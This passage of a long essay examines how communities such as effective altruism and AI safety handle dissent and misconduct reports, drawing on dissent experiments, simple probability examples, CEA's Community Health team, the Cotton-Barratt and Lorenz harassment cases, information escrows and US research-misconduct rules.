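The simulations are more useful for separating two effects of exclusion. Suppose a critic loses her forum account but keeps her grant. Others hear less from her, but she goes on testing the idea they rejected and may come back with results. If she loses the grant but keeps the account, she can still object, but she won't produce new evidence. On Zollman's account of how groups get stuck, losing the grant is worse, especially if nobody else is working on her idea.

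### Real dissenters and assigned ones

A leader who worries that a team agrees too readily may ask someone to argue the other side. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether this devil's advocate can replace a real dissenter, and described two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury claim by computer. They chose compensation from eight bands, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier tests that participants would choose a low figure. The computer supplied all the other members' messages. Each participant saw two others agree with her, while a third either agreed too, argued for high compensation out of conviction, or made the same argument as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Afterwards,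 participants wrote down their thoughts about the case.

People who faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, went on to test three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who typed from a script. In one version they did not know what the advocate believed, in another they knew she disagreed with the position she argued, and in the third they knew she agreed with it. The third advocate differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to play the part. The sincere dissenter still led people to more and better solutions than any of the advocates, whose effects did not differ from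 one another. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone who is playing a role because they cannot change her mind.

These experiments measured ideas rather than correct answers, and their participants were strangers reading scripted messages. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) cite reviews which found that assigned critics, or devil's advocates, do improve group decisions, although they suspect that the benefit may come from the structure such techniques impose on a discussion.

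In their own experiment, which had a right answer, groups of three students had to choose one of four candidates for a pilot's job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student knew all of the best candidate's bad points but only some of the good ones, and all of the other candidates' good points but only some of the bad ones. A group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew.

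When all three students in a group initially preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups chose the right one. When the students disagreed but were all wrong, 12 of 46 groups chose correctly, and when one student already favoured the right candidate, 26 of 42 did. The benefit of a mistaken dissenter was barely statistically significant, and a 1985 experiment had found no such benefit, so this result calls for some caution. Disagreement had a clearer effect on discussion. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15 and brought up 71 per cent of the available facts instead of 54. One group that agreed from the start mentioned no facts about any candidate.

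In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that a majority draws its power from being unanimous, so one challenger "actually liberates people" even when the challenger is wrong. If she is right, a group that drives out a mistaken critic may also lose objections from members who didn't share the critic's views.

### Six voices for a plan and one against

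The loss from silence can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Ten people each have an independent hunch about whether a plan is good, and each hunch has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Before anyone forms a hunch, the plan is as likely to be good as bad. Six hunches favour it and four oppose it.

Each favourable hunch multiplies the odds that the plan is good by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each unfavourable one divides them by the same amount. The four unfavourable hunches cancel four of the six favourable ones, leaving two. The odds are therefore (7/3)², about 5.4 to 1, which gives the plan about an 84 per cent chance of being good.

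If three of the four opponents keep quiet, a reader who counts only those who speak sees six against one. The odds become (7/3)⁵, about 69 to 1, or a chance of nearly 99 per cent. Although nobody has lied, the reader's doubt has fallen from about one in six to about one in seventy.

A reader who knows how the silence came about can sometimes undo the error. The same seven voices support very different conclusions:

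| What the reader knows about the silent members | Chance that the plan is good |
|---|---|
| Ten people in the group; the silent three were simply busy | 99% |
| Ten people; supporters stay silent a quarter of the time, opponents three-quarters | 95% |
| Ten people; only opponents ever stay silent | 84% |
| Twelve people; only opponents ever stay silent | 50% |

To interpret silence, then, a reader needs to know both the size of the group and people's reasons for keeping quiet. Someone in a meeting can count the people present and may know who is afraid of whom, but a forum reader knows neither and can't tell which row of the table applies.

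The silent opponents are misled as well. Each of them hears six people speak for the plan and one against. If they take those views at face value and add their own doubt, they end up about 97 per cent confident that the plan is right. They may then sincerely support it, so if the organiser asks everyone for an honest view after the discussion, all ten may say yes. A private poll has to be taken before anyone speaks, while four people still have doubts.

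Zollman's result does not support silencing critics, because his isolated researchers see a smaller but unbiased sample of the evidence, whereas a group that discourages opponents sees a sample biased towards its plan. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model in which some researchers simply push their own view, and in that model the better-connected groups did better.

### When dissent does damage

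Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, accept that dissent usually helps science, but argue that some of it slows research down. Scientists can spend years answering objections with little merit, and can become afraid to work on a subject or to state their findings as firmly as the evidence allows.

Biddle and Leuschner's main example is the climate scientist Michael Mann, whose "hockey stick" graph of 1998 showed a steep recent rise in temperature. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, claimed in 2003 that the shape came from bad data, and in 2005 that it came from a statistical choice. Biddle and Leuschner say that the 2003 paper used an incorrect version of the data and that the 2005 paper discarded the warming pattern as if it were noise. McIntyre and McKitrick have continued to defend their criticism. A National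 Research Council panel agreed in 2006 that the statistical method was a poor one, but found that it had little effect on the result. By then Joe Barton, a congressman who chaired a powerful committee, had written to Mann demanding his funding sources, computer code and research history. Barton's staff defended the letters as routine oversight. Mann wrote that they took up a great deal of his time and led him to look for lawyers.

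Biddle and Leuschner think motive is a poor test for telling harmful dissent from useful dissent. Scientists commonly set out to get a particular result, and ambition or money can push them towards neglected ideas. Motives are also hard to prove, and some climate sceptics are sincere. They propose instead that dissent is harmful when it breaks established research standards, wrongly rejecting the accepted view would have severe consequences, and the dissenters guard against losses to producers at the expense of the public, with different people bearing each kind of loss. They allow that other dissent may do harm too.

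*On epistemically detrimental dissent*, a direct response, argues that neither agendas nor severe consequences are necessary or sufficient for dissent to damage inquiry, and so rejects both as tests. It focuses instead on whether dissent involves skewed science and succeeds in spreading it to the public.

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object to the search for tests that identify bad dissent. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) they argue that no proposed criterion does this reliably, partly because honest scientists disagree about the standards themselves. Efforts to discredit bad dissenters can also frighten off good ones. They would rather work on public trust in science and on the disagreements about values that often lie behind disputes about facts.

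Their worry seems especially strong in a mission-driven community. Members who believe that lives depend on their plan will think that wrongly rejecting it would have severe consequences, so every critic meets that condition and it cannot distinguish among them. A better test is whether the work is skewed and reaches a wide public. Few members who object inside a small movement have a large audience, but an AI company that ran a slanted safety evaluation and promoted it widely would meet both parts of the test.

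Observers inside the group can learn more from a critic's conduct than from her opinions. A useful critic responds to the answers she gets, revises her objection when an answer is good, and holds her own claims to the standard of evidence she expects from others. Someone who repeats an answered objection word for word takes up other people's time, whatever the motive. That lost time was central to a LessWrong dispute over one persistent critic. A group can reduce it without judging anyone's sincerity by publishing one careful reply and pointing later askers to it. This works only if the reply is good, so someone other than its writer should check it.

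### Scientists who lost out for disagreeing

Since the 1980s, the Australian social scientist Brian Martin has been collecting cases of scientists who lost jobs, grants or chances to publish after criticising nuclear power, pesticides or water fluoridation. Employers usually give some other reason, often poor performance. Martin therefore suggests looking for a double standard by checking whether a colleague with a similar record who had not dissented got the same treatment.

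Jason Delborne, who studies science and society, examined the case of Ignacio Chapela at Berkeley. In 2001 Chapela and David Quist reported in *Nature* that DNA from genetically modified maize had reached traditional varieties in Mexico. Other scientists attacked their methods, and the journal announced in 2002 that the evidence had not justified publication. Berkeley refused Chapela tenure in 2003 and granted it in 2005. His supporters blamed the refusal on his opposition to a research contract between his college and the biotechnology firm Novartis, but the university denied any connection. Delborne treats dissent as something a scientist does after meeting resistance, so in his account Chapela became a dissenter through the long fight over his result, which was unwelcome from the beginning.

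Chapela's critics may have been right about some of his methods even if the university treated him unfairly. A group that settles only whether a critic's methods were sound, or only whether the critic was treated fairly, will be tempted to assume the answer to the other question.

Neither man's work can show how often dissenters suffer, because both looked for cases in which they did. The scientists they studied also tended to face an industry or government department with money at stake. An employee who criticises an AI company is in a similar position. Someone who falls out with a small nonprofit over strategy may have no such opponent, and may instead hear less and less from people who still agree with them about nearly everything. Martin's comparison works in both settings if someone can find enough similar colleagues to compare.

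### Private evidence in AI safety

Much of what people in AI safety know about plans and one another never appears on a forum. They share it through drafts, phone calls between funders, and warnings among friends. Private evidence is hard to count properly, but there are decent reasons to keep it private. Some technical ideas may be dangerous to publish, people who report harassment often want privacy, and a public accusation can ruin someone who did nothing wrong.

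Funders risk counting the same opinion several times. Suppose three funders each call an applicant's former manager, who thinks the applicant is unreliable and whose judgements on such matters are right 70 per cent of the time. The funders then compare notes. If each says only "we heard concerns", they may treat one opinion as three and become about 93 per cent sure, when the evidence supports only 70 per cent. Naming the source to one another would fix this, but the manager may have spoken on condition that they keep the source private.

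References have the opposite fault, because most colleagues of a man who mistreats people will have had no trouble with him. If he mistreats one colleague in ten, there is a 53 per cent chance that six colleagues picked at random will all have had good experiences with him. If he picks the six himself, they almost certainly will. So six good references do little to clear him, and one first-hand account of harm should count for far more than the single opposing vote did in the example of the plan. How much more depends on how often such accounts are mistaken, which a funder usually has to guess.

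Publishing the counts would help, even where what people said has to stay private. An organisation that asks staff about a plan could announce that it asked 40 people, 25 answered and 9 had serious doubts. Readers would still have to guess why 15 didn't answer, but they would know how many didn't. The counts are less useful in a team of five, where everyone can work out who the doubters are. They also don't help much with misconduct across a community whose size nobody knows. Similarly, the confidential accounts that Lorenz and her colleagues are collecting can establish that certain things happened, and perhaps that several people independently describe the same employer, but they can't show how common such treatment is.

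Private circulation also fails Longino's first condition, because people can't criticise evidence they never see. If a private warning to funders is false, neither the applicant nor a former colleague who knows better can correct it.

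## Receiving a report

Private warnings are hard to correct partly because they start with someone upset talking to a person they trust, who decides on the spot what to write down, what to promise and whom to tell. A careful listener can save everyone trouble later, including the accused.

Most complaints never reach anyone with the power to act on them. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2018) reviewed the research on universities in *Sexual Harassment of Women* and concluded that formal reporting is the least common response to harassment. In one survey they cited, 6.4 per cent of the graduate students who had experienced harassment had reported it. In an Ipsos poll of more than 5,000 scientists in 117 countries, published in 2023 for the L'Oréal Foundation, about one in five of those who had experienced sexual harassment had told their institution. The two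 surveys used different definitions and samples, so they don't show that reporting has improved. According to the National Academies, women often stay silent because they fear retaliation or expect nothing to happen.

### What the Community Health team offers

In effective altruism (EA), the main place to take a complaint about someone outside your own workplace is the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). People can write to a staff member, fill in a form without giving a name, or ask for a live text chat from an anonymous email address, according to CEA's 2023 update *Community Health & Special Projects*.

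Wise, Low and Darnell, the team's three community liaisons, ask people to have "a low bar for getting in touch", because small complaints can reveal a pattern. In one of their lightly fictionalised examples, Aisha found some of James's comments sexist but thought he was probably clueless, and wanted nothing done unless others complained. Nobody else did, so the team took no action. The liaisons refer workplace disputes to the employer and problems within a local group to its organiser. Anyone who distrusts one liaison, perhaps because she is a friend of the accused, can write to another.

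The person reporting can also limit who learns what. Under the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024), they can ask a caseworker to keep identifying details even from the caseworker's teammates, or to tell the accused only the general type of concern. Staff may ask for permission to do more, but with a few exceptions they accept a refusal.

In *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*, Wise (2022) explains why she won't break a confidence even for the good of the community, which some universities allow their staff to do. Breaking one might solve a problem now, but the person who confided in her and their friends would be much less willing to tell her about the next one. This prediction seems right to me for a small community where people talk, though nobody has measured the effect.

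The promise has a drawback, which Wise illustrates with "Steve", a composite of several real people. An ex-partner found him intimidating during an argument, and members of his former local groups described him as pushy. None of them would let Wise tell him they had spoken. She barred him from CEA's events and could not tell him why. She accepts that some of these decisions will be wrong, and says that hearing from the accused has sometimes greatly changed her view of a case.

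CEA's community health team has limited options when it receives a report. It can talk to the accused person about their behaviour, keep them out of CEA's events, tell other groups or employers, or, very rarely, warn the public. When the team considered doing more in AI safety in 2023, it acknowledged that it would have fewer ways to act there, since a ban from CEA's events matters less to people who don't attend them.

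Wise counted 19 cases over a year, roughly 2021, and published anonymised summaries of them. She barred two people from at least one CEA conference, and moderators removed a third from a Facebook group. Three cases involved a grantmaker. In one, a funder had heard a vague report of misconduct by someone in its field. Wise traced the source, found that the concern was less serious than the rumour suggested, and, with permission, told the funder. Without someone in her position, the funder might have gone on believing the rumour.

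### What goes on file, and who else may see it

The team keeps case records, which a court could require CEA to hand over. A useful record separates what the reporter saw from what others told them, and notes the date, any exact words people remember, and who the reporter has agreed may know. It also needs a date for asking the reporter about permission again, because people change their minds. Without a note of the permissions, a new caseworker has to choose between doing nothing and risking a breach of trust.

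The Centre for Effective Altruism lists several situations in which staff may have to share information against the reporter's wishes:

- Someone is in serious danger. The team says it has used information this way once since 2015.
- The misconduct happened in person at a conference or office run by Effective Ventures (EV), the charity that housed CEA when the policy came out.
- The victim works or volunteers for EV.
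- A court, regulator or safeguarding law requires disclosure.
- The complaint concerns a possible crime or other serious misconduct by someone associated with EV or effective altruism.

Read literally, the last item covers most of the serious complaints the team could receive. The staff say that in practice EV's lawyers very rarely ask for identifying details, and that EV has shared private information for legal reasons only once, with the consent of everyone concerned. A cautious person would still ask before giving names, and CEA has an assistant who will check whether someone works for EV. The person asking can write from a throwaway address and add a few decoy names. They can also describe a hypothetical case to a caseworker. EV had already announced that its projects would become independent, so anyone reporting now also has reason to ask whose lawyers might see the case.

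The team has declined to promise that it will never act against someone who makes a report, because two people often have complaints about each other and it doesn't want to favour whoever reports first.

### Other places to take a complaint

Wise and her colleagues often refer people elsewhere, and sometimes they should.

| Channel | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | Can question staff, separate them and start discipline | Works for the employer and has no power over outsiders |
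| Ombudsperson, a neutral adviser inside an institution | Confidential and informal, so people can think through their options | Usually can't investigate or impose anything, and keeps few records |
| Police | Can compel evidence and arrest a dangerous person | Slow, and limited to crimes |
| Anonymous hotline | Protects people who would otherwise say nothing | Follow-up is hard, and two reports may come from one person |
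| Warnings between members | Fast, and need no institution | Often miss newcomers, and the accused can't correct errors |

Human resources can do the most inside a single employer, but formal complaint systems have a mixed record. The sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev (2019), in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs*, followed 805 US companies over 32 years. The number of women in management fell after companies introduced formal grievance procedures for harassment. Dobbin and Kalev think this is partly because the procedures provoke retaliation without satisfying the women who complain. A former CEA employee writes in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* that, as she understood it, the Community Health team had tried to help in one harassment case and CEA had told it to leave the matter to human resources. Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, has apologised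 for failures in handling the case.

An ombudsperson suits someone who hasn't decided what they want. Large universities often have one. Few AI safety nonprofits are big enough to pay for their own, but several could share one. The best evidence for hotlines comes from fraud. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 study of workplace fraud, 43 per cent of cases were discovered through a tip. An auditor can often check the accounts a fraud tip points to without knowing who sent the tip, whereas a harassment complaint usually depends on the word of the person who made it.

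Warnings between friends probably prevent a lot of harm, though no one can measure how much. People hear them roughly in proportion to how many friends they have, so a student at her first conference is the least likely to be warned.

### What the team knew about Owen Cotton-Barratt

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, joined the board of EV UK, then called CEA UK, in 2020. CEA was one of EV UK's projects, so the board oversaw CEA's Community Health team.

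In 2021 a woman told Wise that several years earlier she had stayed at his home while visiting Britain for a job interview, and that he had made a sexual remark to her. He has since said that the two were friends who spoke unusually openly, and that he badly misjudged the situation and failed to notice how much power he had.

Wise was also his friend and told the woman so. They went ahead because neither could think of a better option. With the woman's agreement, Wise spoke to him and to some of his colleagues, and researchers he mentored got an email inviting them to raise concerns with Wise. He apologised, and the woman told Wise she felt relieved. The response would look fairly good if that had been the only complaint.

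Wise had already heard about an earlier situation from a third party. She learned of another by asking a woman on a hunch. Then, a few months before February 2023, Cotton-Barratt told her that he had made another woman uncomfortable, and Wise did not contact that woman. Only one of the four accounts Wise had came from a woman who approached her with a complaint.

Hardly anyone else knew about them. According to Messinger, who then ran the team, Wise had told her manager in 2021 that there were concerns but, as far as either remembered, had given few details. The other caseworkers knew nothing. Wise had also spoken to Toby Ord, then a board member, but she approached him as Cotton-Barratt's colleague at an Oxford institute, and they discussed preventing further problems there.

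On 3 February 2023 TIME described the woman's experience without naming anyone. Wise told the boards of EV's British and American charities that day, and Cotton-Barratt resigned on 11 February. Zabel, Beckstead and the other remaining members of the British board made this public on 20 February and announced an outside investigation. Under their statement, a reader asked whether Cotton-Barratt would have stayed on the board without the article. Wise replied that she hoped she would eventually have told the board, but might not have.

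The woman had not asked Wise to keep the matter from the board, and Wise did not think they had discussed it, so confidentiality does not seem to explain the delay. Wise later wished she had asked the women whether a colleague could give a second opinion or take over the case. In many intake failures, the caseworker is probably keeping a secret that the reporter would have let her share.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills investigated, and Effective Ventures (EV) published its boards' conclusions in 2024. The boards found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, sometimes after Wise had told him that such behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case, he had kept trying to make contact after being asked to stop. He said that last finding confused him, but he called the overall impression "broadly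 accurate" and accepted a two-year ban from EV's activities.

The boards found no clear evidence that the friendship had biased Wise. They found that she had no formal way to hand the case over and no policy on when to tell the board, and that few people could check her decisions. They thought the team should have tried harder to get more information from at least one of the women, but they considered the mistakes unintentional and disciplined nobody. Restricting the full report to the boards and their lawyers protected the witnesses but leaves outsiders unable to check the reasoning.

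Most cases now go to more than one caseworker, particularly those involving someone with power in the community. The team set out to build a system that flags complaints about the same person when they reach different caseworkers. The team also passes cases on more readily when one of its members has a personal tie. The boards ordered written policies on escalation and conflicts of interest, and EV began checking with the team before appointing new board members.

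Handing a case to a colleague helps when a team member is friends with someone involved, but not when the complaint is about someone who sits above the whole team. For those complaints, the team planned to ask an outsider for an independent view, but admitted that a suitable person might not always be willing. Outsiders were hard to find even among the people who offered to listen to worried members after the resignation. One worked for another EV project and a second was paid from a CEA grant.

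Some members wanted a separate team with its own funding. Messinger saw the appeal but worried that two teams would find it harder to spot a pattern.

### One office or five

A simple example illustrates her worry. Suppose one person harms ten people, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of reporting it, about the rate in the Ipsos poll. If all reports go to one office, that office has an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of receiving none, a 27 per cent chance (10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹) of receiving exactly one, and a 62 per cent chance of receiving two or more.

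If the ten victims are instead spread evenly over five organisations that share no information, each organisation has two victims, and the chance that both report is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. The chance that at least one organisation gets two reports is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18 per cent. The same people have made the same reports, but each organisation is likely to treat the one it receives as an isolated incident.

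| Chance that each person reports | One shared office gets two or more | At least one of five separate offices gets two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 5% |
| 20% | 62% | 18% |
| 40% | 95% | 58% |

The bottom row suggests that building trust is another way to catch repeat offenders. If greater trust made people twice as likely to report, five separate offices would do nearly as well as one shared office does at the ordinary reporting rate. If people distrusted the shared office, their chance of reporting would have to drop from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent before that office did no better than five separate ones at the ordinary rate. The example also assumes that the victims are scattered across nonprofits. If all ten worked for the same one, its own office would receive every report and pooling would add nothing.

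Pooling reports also makes mistaken ones more likely to accumulate against the same person. Suppose a community has 2,000 innocent members, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of being mistakenly reported. After ten years, a single shared file would contain two or more reports about eight or nine of them. If five organisations kept separate files, only about two people would have two or more reports in the same file. Two reports may also come from friends who heard about the same event.

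Keeping a central file also creates risks. A hacker could leak it, a lawsuit could expose it, and the people named in it may not know it exists, so they can't correct it. Whoever holds it gains influence over careers. A commenter on the team's 2023 update pointed out that some team members also advised EA Funds, CEA's sister project for grants, and asked whether a clumsy remark at a conference might count against a later grant application.

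I'd treat a second report as grounds for a closer look, not for a penalty. Whoever keeps the file should store first-hand accounts separately from hearsay, delete minor entries after a fixed period, and log everyone who opens the file.

### Holding a report until a second one arrives

An information escrow is meant to provide the benefit of pooling complaints without letting anyone read a lone accusation. *Information Escrows* (Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, 2012) starts from the problem that the first person to accuse someone powerful bears most of the risk. If several victims each wait for another to speak, nobody does. In an escrow, a victim gives a complaint to an intermediary, who forwards it only when a condition is met, such as another complaint about the same person.

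The nonprofit Callisto launched the best-known version on American campuses in 2015. A student could write a time-stamped account of a sexual assault and keep it private, send it to the college, or have it released only if someone else named the same attacker. Callisto no longer sends matches to colleges. It connects matched victims with a lawyer who can explain their options, and encrypts entries so that its own staff can't read them.

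Callisto has reported that students who visited its site were five times as likely to report an assault as those who did not, and that about 15 per cent of people who used its matching feature found a match. The first figure is weak evidence that the site increases reporting, since students who look for a reporting tool were probably already more likely to report. The second is more informative because it suggests that a fair number of victims named someone whom another user had also named.

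There is better evidence for a related idea, giving people deniability. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone. For some workers, they recorded a random share of "no" answers as "yes", and told those workers they were doing so. A recorded "yes" therefore didn't prove that a particular worker had complained. After they corrected for the false answers, reports of sexual harassment were 271 per cent higher than under ordinary questioning, and those of physical harassment 290 per cent higher. The method measures how common harassment is in a team, so it can't support a case against an individual.

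An escrow keeps a lone report sealed, which would happen 27 per cent of the time in the example of the ten victims. A caseworker who could read that report might have warned someone, or asked around on a hunch as Wise did. This is worst when the report describes a violent assault. Escrows therefore do the most good when they attract people who would otherwise have said nothing, and may do harm when they attract people who would have gone to the police. Nobody yet knows how many users belong to each group.

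In a small field, releasing two complaints about the same person can also identify who made them. If only four researchers have worked for that person, he can guess who complained.

The Community Health team already runs an informal escrow. Aisha asked that nobody act on her complaint unless others came forward, which is the condition Ayres and Unkovic describe. But here a caseworker reads the complaint at once. She can notice danger and ask questions, but she may also be a friend of the accused. AI safety could let people choose between a caseworker and an encrypted escrow that covers several employers and funders.

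### Signs that intake is failing

Some failures are visible from outside, and others only to someone who can see the case files:

- Leaders hear about a colleague's behaviour from a journalist, although someone below them already knew.
- Two caseworkers discover by accident that each has a report about the same man.
- Staff can't say what a particular reporter agreed to, or the reporter is surprised by who found out.
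- Only one person understands a case, so nobody can question her judgement or take over while she is away.
- People bring up events from many years ago but hardly any from the past few months. Some delay is normal, but recent victims may have decided that reporting isn't worth it.
- People who have reported once say they wouldn't do it again. A team can find this out by asking them six months later, and could publish the share who say yes without revealing anything about their cases.

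## Investigating a complaint inside an organisation

Once a listener has written a complaint down, somebody has to find out whether it is true. In the invented case of the AI nonprofit, the team leader and the junior tester will probably tell Ruth's director different stories, and they still have to work together in the meantime.

### The steps of a fair investigation

The director should first set the scope by writing a short list of the claims to settle and the rule each would break if true. Ruth's letter makes two claims, that the team leader screamed at the tester and that he told the tester to delete the log of a bad result. Without a list, an inquiry tends to drift towards the team leader's character and his friends' opinions of it. New evidence may justify adding a claim, provided the accused hears about the new claim in time to answer it.

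The investigator shouldn't report to the team leader, be close to either man, or have anything to lose from the result. This often rules out the director, who may have promoted the team leader and dismissed earlier complaints about him. Small organisations usually hire an outside lawyer, which helps, but the organisation still writes the lawyer's instructions, pays the lawyer and may be the only one to read the full report. Staff can learn a lot about an investigation's independence by asking who will do the interviews and who will receive the written findings.

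Interim protection covers the weeks before anyone knows who is right. The complainant might report to another manager, or either the complainant or the accused might work from a different floor. The arrangement should burden the accused as little as possible, because he may be innocent, without shifting the burden to the complainant. It also needs an end date, or it can become a punishment that nobody decided on.

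The investigator copies the logs and messages before telling the team leader about the complaint and its exact claims. Both men see the relevant evidence and can respond to it. The tester can ask to keep his name from the rest of the office, but he can't be anonymous to the team leader who shouted at him.

Each claim gets its own finding, with reasons. The investigator might conclude that the screaming happened but that the evidence about the log is too weak. Someone else should then decide what to do, since a person who has spent a month building a case is badly placed to judge it. The remedy has to deal with the harm as well as the offender, so the tester may need a different manager or a corrected performance review. If the claims are not upheld, the director may need to tell the team leader's colleagues.

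An appeal goes to someone who had no part in the original decision. Both sides should be able to appeal, but only on stated grounds such as new evidence or an unfair procedure. Without such limits, the better-funded party could keep appealing until the other gave up.

### How American science investigates fraud

Universities in the United States follow a detailed version of these steps when someone accuses a scientist of faking results. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets the rules for institutions that take its research money, and the current version is its *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), also known as 42 CFR Part 93. The rules cover all research funded by the National Institutes of Health. The 2024 version was the first major revision in nearly 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct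 Proceedings* (2024). Institutions had to comply from 1 January 2026, according to *The Final Rule on Research Misconduct Regulations* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

The rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication is making up data. Falsification is manipulating materials or equipment, or changing or leaving out data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is taking someone else's ideas or words without credit. Honest error and differences of opinion do not count, which protects dissenters from colleagues who want to treat an unwelcome result as misconduct.

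A finding of misconduct has to meet three conditions, which Fordham University's *Public Health Service Regulation* reprints in their older wording. The conduct must depart significantly from accepted practice in the field. The person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence must show that the misconduct more likely than not happened, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence.

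If a federal health grant had paid for Ruth's tests, her claim about the log would go to a research integrity officer, who would check whether it described one of the three offences and was specific enough to lead to evidence. It would pass, because deleting a bad result could be falsification. The officer would have to send the claim about the screaming elsewhere, because screaming is not one of the three offences.

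An inquiry follows, normally lasting up to 90 days. Its only purpose is to decide whether the claim may have substance, and it cannot find anyone guilty. The institution should secure the records before or when it tells the team leader about the claim, then give him copies or supervised access where appropriate.

If the inquiry finds enough evidence, a full investigation must begin within 30 days and normally finish within 180. The investigators record and transcribe every interview. The team leader can't attend witness interviews, but he receives the transcripts and has 30 days to comment on the draft report. If the investigation clears him, he can ask the institution to help restore his reputation.

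A different person makes the final decision. Under Albizu University's *Research Misconduct Manual 2021*, for example, the deciding official cannot be the research integrity officer and should have had no part in the earlier stages. The institution then sends its record to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), a unit of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that can reach its own conclusion. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, ORI may also respond to an allegation before, during or after the institution's own process. A scientist whom HHS finds guilty of misconduct can contest the finding before an administrative law judge.

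A nonprofit could adopt most of these practices at little cost. Any organisation can copy the records first, treat the decision to investigate as separate from the verdict, and have one person investigate and another reach the verdict. But a nonprofit can't create its own ORI. AI safety has no body that can inspect an employer's files and overrule the employer, although a large funder could require grantees to accept an outside review.

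The model fits harassment badly in other ways. The rules let institutions handle other misconduct as they see fit (eCFR), so they offer no procedure for most of the complaints that reach the Community Health team. They also treat the person who reports mainly as a witness. An institution need not tell her whether the inquiry led to an investigation, and only the accused can take the case to a judge. That is defensible when the harm is to the scientific literature, but a woman harassed by a colleague needs protection and an answer to her complaint.

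The intent condition in the scientific test also fits harassment complaints poorly, because someone can harass a colleague without meaning to. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, unwanted conduct can be harassment if it has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile or degrading environment. To decide whether the conduct had that effect, a tribunal considers how the person perceived it, the circumstances, and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect.

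### The document at the Centre for Effective Altruism

Frances Lorenz used to work on EA Global, the large conferences run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In February 2026 she described her own harassment case in an EA Forum post, *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, and CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, replied below it. She is now collecting other people's accounts of harassment.

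Lorenz was raped in the summer of 2024, in an incident unconnected with her work. That November a colleague, whom she calls Riley, wrote a long document and sent it to human resources, Robinson, his own manager and two other colleagues. By her account, it described the rape and called it "sex", speculated about her mental health, and mentioned that he had asked her out twice. She has seen only a summary that CEA's lawyers prepared. The lawyers told her that Riley said he had been exploring whether to stay at CEA, and that the document was about more than her. She says he has refused to apologise.

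On 28 October 2024, *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) listed an updated anti-harassment policy among the reforms at CEA's parent charity. Two days earlier, British employers had come under a new legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment of their staff.

Human resources passed the document to the chief operating officer and the legal team. By the end of the case, at least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 staff had received it. One recipient, worried about getting into trouble, told Lorenz about it privately and, some months after receiving it, read parts aloud to her.

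Lorenz went to the Community Health team. Her partner wrote in a comment on the post that the team arranged for Lorenz and Riley to work in separate rooms before CEA asked the team to leave the matter alone. Lorenz says nobody in human resources or management contacted her in the nine months after Riley sent the document. She started eating lunch in her team's room, or skipping it, to avoid Riley.

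In August 2025 Lorenz complained to the legal team. Her team's director pushed for an outside review. CEA hired external counsel to decide the case, but its in-house lawyers conducted the interviews. They didn't show Lorenz the document before the decision. In October they told her that counsel had found the incident to be harassment.

Lorenz had asked CEA to keep Riley away from staff retreats and EA Global temporarily. Her job was to run EA Global, while his attendance was optional. CEA instead ordered them to have no contact but invited both to the same events, and said it was taking other measures it could not disclose. Staff suggested "designated walking paths" and assigned meal times for the office Lorenz and Riley shared. CEA also offered her an occupational health assessment and promised training for managers, but she resigned.

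She then appealed to the board, which appointed a second investigator. He concluded that the conduct was sexual harassment under the Equality Act and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it when Riley wrote and circulated the document. CEA had told him that its staff could be unusually open with their managers, but he did not accept this as mitigation. He found it hard to understand why none of the managers had seen that the material was private and inappropriate, but he found no evidence that they had recognised sexual harassment and ignored it.

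Robinson contacted Lorenz on the day the investigator shared his report. Riley resigned after a process that CEA told Lorenz it had initiated. CEA hired an experienced human resources manager, and Robinson sent Lorenz a written apology that she considered genuine. In the settlement, Lorenz gave up her legal claims in return for compensation. CEA paid for a lawyer to advise her and agreed to leave out the confidentiality clause she had refused to sign. Without that concession, outsiders would probably know nothing about the case.

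### CEA's explanation and the dispute over it

Robinson wrote that CEA had made serious mistakes and that he was among the people whose inaction had harmed Lorenz. He explained that Riley had brought the document to human resources to complain about a colleague's behaviour. An employer has to treat such a complaint confidentially, take it seriously and avoid retaliating, or staff will be afraid to complain at all. CEA had been "too focused on following a standard HR process", and several people had failed to identify and investigate what else the document contained.

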